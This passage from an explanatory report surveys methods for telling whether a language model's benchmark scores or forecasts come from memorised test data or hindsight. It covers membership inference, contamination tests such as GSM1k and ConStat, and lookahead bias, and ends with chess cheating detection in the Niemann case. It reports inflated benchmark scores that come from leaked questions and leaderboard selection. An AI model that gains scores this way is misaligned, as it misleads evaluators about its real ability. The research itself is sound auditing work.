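An AUC also doesn't show how well a score performs at the strict thresholds that an accusation requires. Studies such as *AudioTrace* (2026), which tests audio models, therefore also report the share of seen items that a method detects at a 5% false positive rate. In the tests by Lau and colleagues, the zlib score detected only 27.9% of seen items at that rate.

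A score can miss a text even when training on it affected the model. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) measured such an effect in a controlled experiment with the open model OLMo 2. Yet when the researchers allowed 5% of identifications to be wrong, they identified only 48 of 1,982 scientific papers with one score and about 4 with another. Short posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange were easier to identify, as long as the unseen posts came from the same source.

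All of these scores require token probabilities. A tester can get these from an open model, whose developer has released the parameters, but not from many commercial services. A tester who sees only generated text can ask the model to continue a passage and compare the result with the original. Another option is to check, one position at a time, whether the model's next token matches the original.

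### Why nobody can put a limit on false alarms

The newspaper's 5% is the share of *other* articles that fall below the threshold in this one model. The developer could fairly object that the accusation concerns one particular article, so the relevant figure is how often that article would fall below the threshold in models trained the same way without it. Zhang and colleagues argue that this second figure is the real false positive rate and that nobody outside the company can measure it for a large commercial model.

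To measure the article's influence, the newspaper would have to retrain the model many times without the article. Researchers can do this with small models of their own, but the newspaper doesn't know what else was in the developer's training data or exactly how the training worked. Even with that information, it couldn't afford to repeat the training.

The estimated false positive rate can be very different from the true rate. Suppose that a model trained without the article would still, by chance, predict it well in half of all training runs, but would never predict any of the comparison articles well. The newspaper would then estimate a false positive rate of zero when the true rate is 50%. Zhang and colleagues use this hypothetical example to show that adding more comparison articles cannot reveal the error, because they are all tested on the same finished model.

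Testing the method on an open model with known training data shows how often the method is wrong about that model and those texts, but its error rate may be different for a commercial model.

This is an argument against a guarantee. A score from a well-matched comparison can still be evidence that a model trained on the text, but the newspaper can't prove how strong that evidence is.

### How dates can look like memory

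Texts published after a model's training cutoff are a natural comparison set because the model can't have seen them, but they also differ from older texts in other ways. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this problem using Wikipedia pages from before 2017, which count as seen, and pages from after the start of 2023, which count as unseen. One older page describes a 2014 hurricane, and one newer page describes a Chinese balloon that crossed North America in 2023. A program that searched each page for the year 2023 could sort most of them correctly without using a language model.

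In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) examined the collections of texts that researchers had been using to evaluate membership inference. They found that simple "blind" rules, applied without using the model, could reliably separate texts used in training from texts that were not. A method that scored well on those collections may therefore have detected only differences between the two groups of texts. Das and colleagues conclude that even the leading methods might not detect at all whether a text was used in training.

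The same differences can produce a false accusation. A model whose training data ends in 2022 was trained on a lot of text about 2014, so it may predict an unseen article about that year better than one about events in 2023. If the newspaper sets its threshold using articles from 2023, many of its older articles could fall below it whether or not the model was trained on them.

A blind test, which tries to separate the two groups without consulting the model, is also a useful check on a membership test. If the blind test reaches an AUC of 0.8, a membership test with the same AUC provides no evidence of training. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which studies models that make predictions from tables of data, counts only the excess over such a baseline as evidence of training.

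Another solution is to use texts published close together. Zhang and colleagues recount that Meeus and colleagues compared scientific papers from the month before a model's training cutoff with papers from the month after it, and simple classifiers couldn't tell the two groups apart. This reduces the date problem, but the test covers only papers from around the cutoff. If the developer collected its scientific papers a year earlier, neither group would be in the training data, and the test would find nothing even if the model had trained on thousands of older papers. Older material is also more likely to be memorised, because it has had more time to be copied around the web. Cutoffs aren't always exact either, and OpenAI acknowledges that its training data may include some later material.

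Unpublished drafts avoid the date problem, but publishing a text changes what other people write, as in the *Harry Potter* example. A correct test in that case would require replacing the hero's name on every web page that mentions him and retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about a lawsuit in which authors cited ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books, since a model could learn enough from a book's Wikipedia page to write a summary.

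The training data may also contain close variants of the suspect text. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) recommends that testers who cannot rule these out report at most that the model was trained on some version of the text.

Liu, Zeng and Wei avoid part of the difficulty by looking for questions that a model has *not* seen, which they want to assemble into a benchmark. They compare each candidate question with texts that the model is known to have trained on. Suppose the tester has 99 such texts, and only one of them shows as little sign of training as the candidate. If the model had trained on the candidate, the probability of a result this low would be (1 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 2%. This calculation gives a valid limit on errors only if the known texts resemble the contaminated questions among the candidates. Known training texts are easier to find than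 texts that are certainly unseen but otherwise identical to them, since some developers disclose their main sources.

A benchmark for several models has to be clean for all of them, and checking each model separately doesn't ensure this. In a simulation with four models and a target of at most 10% contaminated questions, keeping only the questions that passed for every model still left 37% contaminated. Liu, Zeng and Wei propose judging each question by its worst result across the models, which left 4% contaminated.

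### Three methods and 335 judgements

A tester who suspects that a model was trained on a whole benchmark can combine weak evidence from many questions. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, by Zarzecki and two colleagues, tried three methods of doing this, all based on token probabilities, on 25 models.

*LLM Dataset Inference* calculates several scores for each text in the suspect set and tests whether, on average, they show more sign of training than the scores of a comparison set the model has not seen. *Post-Hoc Dataset Inference* uses a small language model to write a comparison set when testers have none. *CoDeC* places another item from the same dataset before each text and counts how often this makes the model less confident about the text. The added item should help the model with unfamiliar text, but may not help with text it has memorised, and may even interfere.

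The first round used the Pythia models, which were trained on the training part of a public text collection called the Pile, but not on its test part. With about 2,000 documents from each part of four sources, LLM Dataset Inference gave the right answer in 28 of 32 cases. CoDeC gave the right answer in 16, but only because it flagged all 32 as training data. It seems to detect whether a model is familiar with a kind of text, which is not enough to show that the model was trained on one part of a dataset and not the other.

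Post-Hoc Dataset Inference was right in only 12 cases. Zarzecki and colleagues found that a classifier could separate the real text from the artificial comparison text without consulting the Pythia models, with an AUC between 0.79 and 0.90. The small language model that wrote the comparison text had too little material to learn from, so its writing was easy to recognise. When a version trained on nearly the whole of each source wrote the comparison text, the classifier's AUC fell close to 0.5 and the method was right in 23 cases. A typical benchmark contains far too little text to train such a version.

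LLM Dataset Inference did much worse on realistic benchmarks. The developers of OLMo 2 trained it on the practice questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but not on those of two other benchmarks, MMLU and DROP. The method flagged the practice questions of all three benchmarks for all three sizes of the model, so only three of its nine positive results were correct. The tester had used each benchmark's official test questions as the unseen comparison. These may differ from the practice questions in difficulty or style, which can cause the same problem as a difference in dates.

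The method also missed real training. It detected training on one medical benchmark's practice questions in four of the seven medical models, and training on another benchmark's practice questions in none of them. Because of failures like these, only 201 of the 335 judgements (60%) across all methods and models were correct.

Zarzecki and colleagues then tested models from Google, Alibaba and Meta whose training data isn't fully public. LLM Dataset Inference flagged every family except Google's Gemma 3 on the GSM8K practice questions, and the researchers infer that Google probably didn't train Gemma 3 on them. This is weak evidence, because the same method had missed known training in every medical model on one benchmark. The flags on the other families are also hard to interpret, because the method had raised six false flags on OLMo 2.

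### Asking a model to finish the question

A tester who can't see token probabilities can use *partial-prompt completion*, which means giving the model the first part of a benchmark question and checking whether it produces the rest. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, completed 54.6% of the questions in the MATH-500 benchmark word for word after reading the first 60% of each. It completed almost none of the problems published after its training cutoff.

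*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measures how often such a test raises false alarms. Anand gave seven open models the first 40%, 60% or 80% of each of 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The 2026 problems are newer than all seven models.

Given the first 40% or 60% of a problem, none of the models reproduced the rest exactly. Given the first 80%, they did so in 8.6% of cases, and in 6.2% on the 2026 problems alone. Many AIME problems define an answer as a fraction m/n and end with "Find m + n". After the first 80%, only those few words may remain, and a model can supply them without having seen the problem.

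A looser test counts a completion as a match if most of its words appear in the real ending in the same order. It gave false alarms in 2.1% of cases when the models were given the first 60% of the problem, and in 13.1% when they were given 80%.

The length of the missing part had a similar effect on MATH-500. The table shows the percentage of MATH-500 questions for which each model, when given the first 60% of the question, matched the rest by the looser standard.

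| Model | All questions | At most 8 words missing | At least 25 words missing | After comparison with other model families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 14.6 | 20.2 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.6 | 31.5 | 5.5 | 11.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.8 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.8 | 15.7 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.6 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 9.4 | 17.4 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
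| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 8.0 | 11.8 | 0.0 | 1.6 |

Depending on the model, 49% to 73% of the matches came from questions with at most eight words missing. Stock endings, such as "Express your answer as a common fraction", explained 21% of the matches, though Anand had expected at least 30%. More often, the beginning of the question determined its ending, for example because the last words repeated a quantity defined earlier in the question.

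### Comparing model families

If the beginning of a question gives away its ending, models from other developers should be able to finish it too. Anand therefore counted a match as specific to a model only if models from other families typically did badly on the same question. The last column of the table shows the results. About half of Qwen2.5-7B's matches met this criterion, as did about 40% of the smaller Qwen2.5 model's, but no more than a fifth did for any of the other five models.

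The Qwen2.5 signal also stayed about the same when the prompt included more of the question. As the 7B model's prompt went from 40% to 80% of the question, more of the endings became predictable, and the share of matches before the comparison rose from 13.0% to 35.8%, but the share specific to the model rose only from 9.8% to 12.0%. This is the expected result if the model had memorised particular questions. General mathematical ability is a less likely explanation, because the small Qwen2.5 model had a higher share of specific matches than the larger and newer Qwen3-4B.

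The other model families are a rough substitute for the clean model that the tester can't train. They don't give a guaranteed false positive rate, because they differ from Qwen2.5 in many ways besides their exposure to MATH-500. The comparison can also hide contamination. If every family had memorised a question, all of them would complete it, and the tester would conclude that the ending was predictable without memorisation.

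Later training can weaken the signals that any of these tests rely on, so contamination can be missed. The two R1-Distill models may be an example. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made them by *distillation*, which here means further training Qwen2.5-Math models on answers written by its larger R1 model. Those Qwen models included the one that finished 54.6% of the MATH-500 questions exactly. The distilled 7B version finished 2.6% exactly, and almost none of its looser matches were specific to it. Anand says this is consistent with a missed case of contamination but doesn't prove one, since nobody has measured whether the distilled models still benefit from the leaked questions.

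Matches may also depend little on which questions were in the training data. Olmo 3's full training data isn't searchable, so Anand searched the data of its predecessor, OLMo 2, and a large collection of web text. Olmo 3 matched 1 of the 28 questions with a 15-word extract in the web text, and 16 of the 163 with no such extract in either source. These numbers are small and OLMo 2's data is only a stand-in, but the results suggest that most of Olmo 3's matches came from predictable endings.

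Anand recommends showing the model at most 60% of a question, leaving at least 15 words for it to complete, and treating a negative result as weak evidence.

### How added context changes the next word

Lau and colleagues developed a text-only test that doesn't require the model to recite anything. It works like CoDeC, but needs only the next token the model outputs. The tester gives the model a document up to some position and checks whether its next token matches the document's, then repeats this with extracts from similar documents placed in front.

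If the model wasn't trained on the document, the extracts often help, because they indicate the subject and the usual vocabulary. If it has memorised the document, it will already get many tokens right, and the extracts can only turn those right answers into wrong ones. The score is the share of changes that are for the worse.

One test ran a small Pythia model on a patent from its training data and on another from 2025. For the older patent, the extracts corrected 2 tokens and spoiled 11, so the score was 11/13, or 85%. For the newer one, they corrected 10 and spoiled 1, so the score was 1/11, or 9%.

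The extracts change the model's choice at only about one position in ten, so testing every position would waste most of the effort. The method therefore tests only 16 positions per document, chosen from wording the document shares with the extracts. A test on 100 documents requires at most 3,200 requests to the model.

On 11 open models, the method distinguished seen datasets from unseen ones with an average AUC of 0.952. Three other text-only methods scored between 0.562 and 0.732, and CoDeC, which uses the models' probabilities, scored 0.961. For single documents, the method's AUC was only 0.780, and it detected 17.3% of the seen documents at a 5% false positive rate. The zlib score had almost the same AUC but detected more of the seen documents at that rate.

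Lau and colleagues also checked how the method would perform with a threshold fixed in advance, which they set for each model using unseen datasets from the other models. The method detected 116 of 129 seen datasets and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 unseen ones, a likelihood ratio of about 18.

Six of those nine false alarms were for the same collection of patents from 2025. None of the 11 models had been trained on that collection, so its false positive rate was about 55%, compared with 5% overall. Zhang and colleagues warned about this kind of difference. It was visible here only because the training data of all 11 models was public.

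Most of the unseen datasets were also more recent than the seen ones, so date differences may have contributed to the high AUC. Lau and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole result, because a difference in subject or date wouldn't obviously cause relevant extracts to spoil correct predictions. But a model also gets many tokens right in text that is predictable but not memorised, and the extracts can spoil those predictions too.

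### Five commercial models

Lau and colleagues then applied the test to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and Kimi-k2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The requests cost at most $133 in total. Nobody outside the companies knows what the models were trained on, so Lau and colleagues included some datasets that were very probably in the training data and others from 2026 that probably weren't.

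The test depends on the model continuing a document, but a chatbot usually replies to it instead. Some services let the tester write the start of the reply, which the chatbot should continue. This didn't work for the two Claude models. Without the added extracts, 93% of their responses still read like a chatbot talking to a user, and the right token appeared at only about 1% of positions. Lau and colleagues judged the results for both models unreliable.

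The DeepSeek and Kimi models gave usable responses but no clear result. The datasets they had probably seen scored close to those from 2026. The 2026 datasets may also be a poor baseline for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-k2.6, whose training cutoffs aren't public. On all five models, the widely copied MMLU benchmark scored no higher than the 2026 datasets.

A low score for MMLU doesn't mean the models never saw it. Lau and colleagues think the test loses power as models improve, because a capable model predicts most of a familiar or simple text correctly without the extracts. The extracts then change very few of its predictions, so the score depends on a few tokens. The test may also become harder to run, since some companies no longer let users write the beginning of a newer model's reply.

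## AI scores and forecasts that look too good

A model that doesn't recite a benchmark may still score higher because it has seen it. A reviewer can check for this by testing the model on new questions of the same kind. This *fresh-test comparison* resembles the Chicago retest. If only the old questions leaked, a contaminated model should do worse on the new ones, and the size of the drop indicates how much the leak raised its score. The reviewer needs only the model's answers, so the comparison also works on commercial models. The main difficulty is making sure that the new questions are no harder than the old ones.

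### A second school mathematics test

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a replacement for the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. Human writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and, without help from any language model, wrote new ones that took the same number of steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team dropped any problem where their answer differed from the intended one. After further checks, 1,205 of the 2,108 drafts remained. The last cut made the answers in the two sets similar in size, because models do worse with large numbers.

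The team tested in several ways whether the new problems matched the old ones. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.36 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.07 old ones. Two language models trained on data from before GSM8K's publication also did about equally well on both sets, though they were probably too weak to show much of a difference.

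Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Nearly every version of Microsoft's Phi models and of the French company Mistral's models did worse on them. One model's result can easily be luck, since the score of a model that gets 60% of about 1,200 questions right could differ by up to 4 points between two equally hard tests of that length. Falls across a whole family of models are more convincing, but all the models faced the same new questions, and an unusually hard set would have lowered all their scores. The Claude models did slightly better on the new problems, which makes that explanation unlikely.

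Models that assigned the GSM8K text a higher probability also tended to have larger drops in score on the new problems, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. This suggests that memorised questions account for part of the gap. But even the models with the most inflated scores could do the mathematics. Phi-2's score fell by 6%, and it still solved more than half of the new problems.

The leading models of the time scored almost as well on the fresh test. Their developers may have been more careful about contamination, or the models may have been good enough to solve such problems even without having seen them. Zhang, Da and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of inflation, and the company is unlikely to have protected only its largest model. The best models also had reported scores above 95% on GSM8K, which left little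 room for a leak to raise them. An equal score on a fresh test is therefore weak evidence that a model never saw the old one.

A new test stays fresh only until its questions leak. Zhang, Da and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first, but they had to send the questions to the companies whose models they tested. Singh lists later benchmarks that address this by continually adding questions, such as LiveBench, which draws on recent material, and LiveCodeBench, which collects new programming problems.

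### Subtracting the added difficulty

In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) object that GSM1k came without a statistical test and that slight differences between the two sets might explain some of the drops in score. Their method uses other models to measure the difference in difficulty.

Suppose a model scores 80% on an old benchmark and 70% on a new one. Five reference models take both tests, and the reviewer ranks their scores on each test separately. (These numbers are invented.)

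| Rank | Score on new test | Score on old test |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 88% | 91% |
| Second | 80% | 85% |
| Third | 70% | 76% |
| Fourth | 57% | 64% |
| Fifth | 44% | 52% |

The suspect model's 70% equals the third-best score on the new test. The third-best score on the old test is 76%, so that is what the reviewer should expect from a model of this standard. The 10-point fall therefore splits into two parts:

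80 − 70 = (76 − 70) + (80 − 76) = 6 + 4.

Six points are due to added difficulty, and four are suspected contamination. An excess of at least four points would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time if each test has 1,000 questions, and about 14% of the time if each has 250. Both figures treat the reference scores as exact, so they understate how often chance would produce such an excess.

ConStat uses about 20 reference models and a hypothetical model that guesses. It fits a smooth curve through the ranked scores, then resamples both the models and the questions to estimate the uncertainty. The correction can also enlarge a gap. In an example from Dekoninck and colleagues, a model scores 72% on the original benchmark and 60% on an easier comparison test. The raw gap is 12 points, but a model that scores 60% on the easier test would be expected to score only 37% on the original, so the excess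 is 35 points.

The result is reliable only if the reference models are uncontaminated. If a leak had raised all five old scores in the table by two points, an uncontaminated model would have scored 74%, and the suspect model's true excess would be six points instead of four. Dekoninck and colleagues test each reference model against the others to find the worst cases, but this check would miss contamination that all of them share.

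The researchers validated ConStat on 61 models that they had fine-tuned on benchmark questions or reworded versions of them. They trained on only half of each benchmark so that they could use the other half to measure the true gain. ConStat detected 98.4% of the inflated models using newly generated comparison questions. The best rival method, which looks for signs of memorised text, detected 70.5%, even after they tuned it on questions known to be clean. ConStat's estimates also tracked the true gains closely. The one model it missed on GSM8K had gained about five points, so ConStat could easily miss an excess of four points.

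Among released models, ConStat estimated that Mistral 7B's 39% on GSM8K was about 8 points too high. On ARC, a set of science questions, it estimated excesses of about 7 points for Llama 3 70B and about 6 for Yi-34B. The Mistral 7B finding fits the GSM1k results. The evidence on Phi-2 is less clear, since its GSM1k score fell but ConStat found no significant excess with newly generated questions.

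The estimated inflation depends heavily on the comparison test. When Dekoninck and colleagues compared GSM8K with MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, Phi-2's score appeared to be inflated by 36 points. They suspect that most of this came from the format, because GSM8K lets a model write out its working, while MathQA, as they ran it, required an immediate choice between options. Rewording the original questions avoids such differences but misses any gain that survives rewording, as the gains in Singh's experiment did.

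An inflated score doesn't prove that a model trained on the test questions, either. ConStat estimated an excess of about 9 points on GSM8K for each of three models at the top of a public leaderboard. Thousands of models compete there, and developers often pick settings by their benchmark results. Someone who builds a hundred versions and submits the highest-scoring one will tend to get an inflated result even if none of them trained on the test. Dekoninck and colleagues count this as contamination because they define the term by its effect on the score. A reviewer enforcing a rule against training on test questions would need a narrower definition and other evidence.

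### Forecasting the past

Researchers often *backtest* a forecaster by giving it information from some past date and asking it to predict what happened next. If the forecaster is a language model, its training data may include the outcome, which is the forbidden input here. A correct answer could then come from either skill or recall.

Suppose a researcher gives a model trained on text up to 2023 the news from early 2007 and asks whether house prices will fall. The answer is yes. To tell whether later text influenced it, the researcher would need to compare it with the answer from the same model trained only on text up to early 2007, which might have been yes or no. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) prove in *The Memorization Problem* that the fully trained model's outputs can't reveal what that other answer would have been, whatever instructions the researcher adds. A wrong answer is no more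 informative, because the model may be reproducing what people believed in 2007. Like the impossibility proofs of Tschantz and colleagues, this proof doesn't show how often recall is the real explanation.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested GPT-4o's recall by asking it for economic figures, giving only their names and dates. The model's stated cutoff was October 2023. The average error in its answers for the monthly change in US payrolls rounded to 0.00% for the nine years before the cutoff and was 97% afterward. A forecaster who hadn't seen the figures would not be exactly right month after month, so this pattern leaves little doubt that the model had been exposed to them. It doesn't show that the model used them in any particular forecast.

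Another of their tests shows that checking only the size of errors can miss recall. When GPT-4o had no other information, its figures for the S&P 500 index were off by 0.61% on average for dates before the cutoff and 16.87% for dates after it. When the prompt also gave the index for the previous two days, the errors were 0.50% and 0.64%, because anyone who knows yesterday's figure can come close to today's. But GPT-4o got the direction of the daily change right 80.8% of the time before the cutoff and 54.4% after it.

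Telling the model to ignore later information does not reliably prevent it from using that information. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth in each quarter exceeded 2.5%. When only the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) contained this limit, accuracy was 97.6% up to 2010 and 98.0% afterwards. When the user's message repeated the limit, the model declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and was right on 69% of the rest. The model may still have recalled the later growth figures and only withheld them, even though this result looks more like compliance.

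### Looking for recall across many forecasts

A large set of forecasts can show whether recall improves accuracy on average. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) asked Llama 3.3 70B whether a named company's shares went up or down on a given date, with "unknown" as a third option. They measured recall as the total probability the model gave to "up" and "down". For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when its shares more than tripled at one point after news of a government loan, the probability of "up" was about 99.99%. Average recall fell to almost zero for dates after the model's cutoff in December 2023.

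They then asked for forecasts based on news headlines and checked whether the forecasts were better where recall was stronger. On average, a forecast one step more positive was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. Where recall was one standard deviation stronger, that figure rose by 0.067 points, or about a third. In a similar test on companies' capital spending, the increase was about 12%, and the evidence for it was weaker.

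Days that a model recalls well are often days of big news, when a headline might predict more even for a reader who doesn't know the outcome. Gao and colleagues point out that the link between recall and accuracy disappeared after the cutoff. This gives their explanation only limited support, because recall was close to zero for nearly all the later dates, leaving little variation to compare. Their test also requires token probabilities.

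### Answers hidden in the question

A forecaster can benefit from hindsight even if its training data contains none. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a researcher in 2025 includes only questions with known answers, the answer must be no, because a yes could not be confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. Anyone who knows how the researcher chose the questions can work this out.

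At least 3.8% of the forecasting questions in a set by Halawi and colleagues revealed their answers this way, as did at least 10% in a set by Tao and colleagues. Questions written afterwards from news reports can be worse, because newspapers report what happened more often than what didn't. On one such set, even weak classifiers answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly.

Web searches can leak the answer too. Paleka and colleagues limited a search for "jan 6" to pages from before 2020 and still got prominent results about US politics. The date became strongly associated with US politics only after the attack on the Capitol in 2021. One result had the wrong date. Another was an article about the Electoral College, which probably ranked highly because the search engine reflected later events.

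### Hiding names and dates

If recall depends on recognising the company and the date, a researcher can remove both. *Entity neutering* replaces names, numbers, places and dates with neutral labels. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI trading systems, describes tests by Jeon and Lee of whether models "blindfolded" in this way can still trade.

GPT-4o could often identify a company even after the text had been neutered to hide its identity. Lopez-Lira and colleagues neutered the opening statements from companies' earnings calls and gave them to GPT-4o, which named the right company for every statement from Apple, Meta and Microsoft, for 66% of those from large companies in general and for 31% of those from small ones.

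Single headlines were harder to identify. For the largest companies, GPT-4o was right 7.5% of the time, about five times the rate from random guessing. But always naming the company with the most headlines would have been right 7.0% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of recognition.

Even if a model fails to name the company, it might still recognise the industry or the economic conditions, so the masking may not have worked. Masking also removes information that an honest forecaster would use, so if masked forecasts are worse, the researcher can't tell whether the masking removed hindsight or useful facts.

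In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) try to suppress a model's recall of outcomes without changing the text it reads. They search for a prompt that brings out the memorised outcomes, then reduce their influence on the model's answers. Across eleven models, this raised the correlation between performance rankings before and after the cutoff from 0.779 to 0.846. With so few models, the improvement may be partly luck, and a reviewer still can't tell how much hindsight remains.

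### Models trained only on older text

*Large Language Models* (2024), an econometric guide to using these models, argues that economists can manage leakage by choosing models and research designs carefully. One option is a model whose training data stops at a known date. Checking that an article from 2007 was absent from the training data isn't enough, because other training text about the 2008 crash may change how the model interprets the article.

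*DatedGPT* (2026) presents a family of models with a separate cutoff for each year from 2013 to 2024. The 2015 version can't contain information about what happened in 2016 if the dates on its training text are right. Those dates can be wrong because websites change old pages without changing the date. Paleka and colleagues also note that many databases hold Enron's earnings for 1998 to 2001 only as the company corrected them in 2002.

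These models come close to a clean case, but they are different from the system being tested and usually weaker. DatedGPT has only 1.3 billion parameters, so its success or failure is little evidence of whether a much larger model's forecasts came from skill. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that date limits reduce performance and suggests measuring hindsight by comparing a dated model with an undated one of similar size. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reports that dated models with up to 4 billion parameters approach the language skills of undated models such as Gemma 3 4B, but dated models still can't match the largest commercial ones.

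Researchers using dated models disagree about how much hindsight matters. *DatedGPT* reports a gain from hindsight in financial forecasting that is far too large to be chance. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, found that their dated model predicted next-day share returns about as profitably, relative to risk, as leading undated models. They concluded that hindsight bias was modest in that task. Both results may be right, because the bias depends on the model and the task.

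### Waiting for the answer

Testing models on events that haven't happened yet rules out recall. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) tests models this way on economic indicators before their official release. Many researchers instead use events that happened between a model's training cutoff and the test. This is quicker but less secure, because a web search can still find the answer and stated cutoffs aren't exact. Paleka and colleagues advise leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff or counting only events after the model's release.

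The sample from after a model's cutoff is often too small to be useful. Suppose a model is right in 70% of months over a long period before its cutoff, but would be right in only 55% without recall. A reviewer with 17 later months, the number that Lopez-Lira and colleagues had for several indicators, would detect the drop only about a third of the time at a false positive rate of 4%. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore reject the common practice of presenting the earlier results as the main finding and using a few later months as a check. Even a clear drop could have another cause, such as the later period being harder to predict.

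A model can score well on predicting future events without much skill of its own. Many test questions come from prediction websites, where a model may find the crowd's forecast and copy it. Paleka and colleagues propose scoring models by how much they improve on the crowd's forecast.

A model can also top a ranking through bold guesses that happen to be right. Suppose every question on a test depends on one election that either party is equally likely to win. A forecaster who answers 50% every time has an average squared error of 0.25. One who answers as if one party is certain to win has an error of 0 if that party wins and 1 if it loses, which averages 0.5. The second forecaster is worse on average, but if several models bet on different parties, one of them will top the ranking. Testing over separate periods with different starting dates would show that the top score was luck, but it would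 take much longer.

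## Cases in which the process later came to light

Reviewers can rarely tell from the outputs alone whether skill, luck or a forbidden input produced a score that looks too good. Occasionally someone confesses afterwards or an investigator reads the logs, and reviewers can then check their inferences. These cases aren't a representative sample, because people mostly investigate results that already looked odd.

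### Comparing a player's moves with a computer's

Chess engines are programs that play far better than any human. If a player secretly consults one, its advice is the forbidden input and the player's moves are the output. Counting how many moves match the engine's first choice isn't enough to show that a player had help, because strong players find many of those moves themselves and some positions have only one sensible move.

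Kenneth Regan, a professor who advises the International Chess Federation (FIDE), designed a test that allows for both the player's rating and the position. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, describe how it works. An engine scores the candidate moves in each position. A model fitted to millions of games then uses the gaps between those scores to estimate the probability, rᵢ, that a player of a given skill would choose the engine's favourite. If mᵢ is 1 when the player did choose it and 0 otherwise, the test calculates

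z = (Σmᵢ − Σrᵢ) / √(Σrᵢ(1 − rᵢ)).

The top line is the number of matches above the model's prediction, and the bottom line is the standard deviation of that number for an honest player.

As an invented example, suppose a chess player makes 200 moves over nine games, not counting memorised openings. In 100 of the positions, one move is clearly best, and someone of her rating finds it 80% of the time. In the other 100, several moves are almost equally good, and she would pick the engine's favourite 30% of the time. She should match the engine about 110 times, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If she matches it 122 times, her z-score is about 2, which is unremarkable. In practice, a player attracts suspicion at a z-score of around 4, and she would have to match the engine 135 times to reach that.

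If the model is right, an honest player reaches a z-score of 4 about once in 30,000 tournaments, so someone who screens 100,000 performances should expect about three false alarms. Regan warns about this problem, which arises when cheating is rare and many performances are tested.

### Hans Niemann online and in person

On 4 September 2022 Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American grandmaster, beat the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, at the Sinquefield Cup in St. Louis. Carlsen withdrew from the tournament the next day. Niemann then said he had cheated online at 12 and 16, but denied ever cheating in person. Carlsen later said he believed Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than he had admitted.

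Chess.com, the site where he had played those online games, published its *Hans Niemann Report* (2022) a month later. The report concluded that Niemann had "likely" cheated in more than 100 online games between 2015 and 2020, some for prize money. Its table covers 112 games from eleven events and matches.

Some evidence did emerge of how Niemann played the online games. According to the report, Chess.com closed his account in 2020 over suspicious play, and he admitted to cheating in a private call and again in later messages. These admissions support the inference that he cheated online, but the number of games is less certain. TarjeiJS reports in *Carlsen Not Guilty On 3/4 Counts In Niemann Ruling* that Regan's own analysis put it at 32 to 55. FIDE also found that some of the games were rated and that he played some of them after turning 17, contrary to what he had said.

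Chess.com measures how closely a player's moves resemble an engine's on a scale from 0 to 150. An engine playing alone typically scores 125 or more, and the highest score Chess.com had measured for a human over several games was about 100. The play that led to Niemann's ban scored 85.5. In a table of 25 strong players who had confessed to cheating, including Niemann, only one scored above 100, and the lowest scored 69.9. A threshold of 100 would have missed the other 24. Chess.com uses the score only as a warning. Grandmasters and other analysts then examine the moves, the time spent on them and the player's past results.

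The table can't show how often Chess.com accuses honest players, because it includes only people who confessed. The site also offers a second chance to players who admit to cheating, so an innocent player might have a reason to confess.

Chess.com's report found no direct evidence that Niemann cheated in games played in person. It called his rise, the fastest of any top player in modern classical chess, "statistically extraordinary". But in his 2022 games against strong opponents, he ranked sixth of 13 comparable players on Chess.com's scale and had fewer near-perfect games than most of them. Chess.com also warned that it had built its tools for games of an hour or less. In a game lasting several hours, a strong human has time to play more like a computer.

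According to ChessBase's *FIDE Ethics Commission fines Carlsen 10,000 euros*, FIDE investigators then reviewed the anti-cheating measures at the Sinquefield Cup and spoke to the organisers, none of whom had noticed anything suspicious about Niemann's behaviour. Regan analysed that tournament and 13 others from the previous three years and found no statistical evidence of cheating.

In its *Decision on the Magnus Carlsen / Hans Niemann case*, FIDE's ethics commission considered Carlsen's suspicion reasonable, given Niemann's admitted online cheating and Chess.com's report. It cleared Carlsen of making a reckless accusation but fined him €10,000 for withdrawing from the tournament without a valid reason. The claim that Niemann cheated in person remains unproved.

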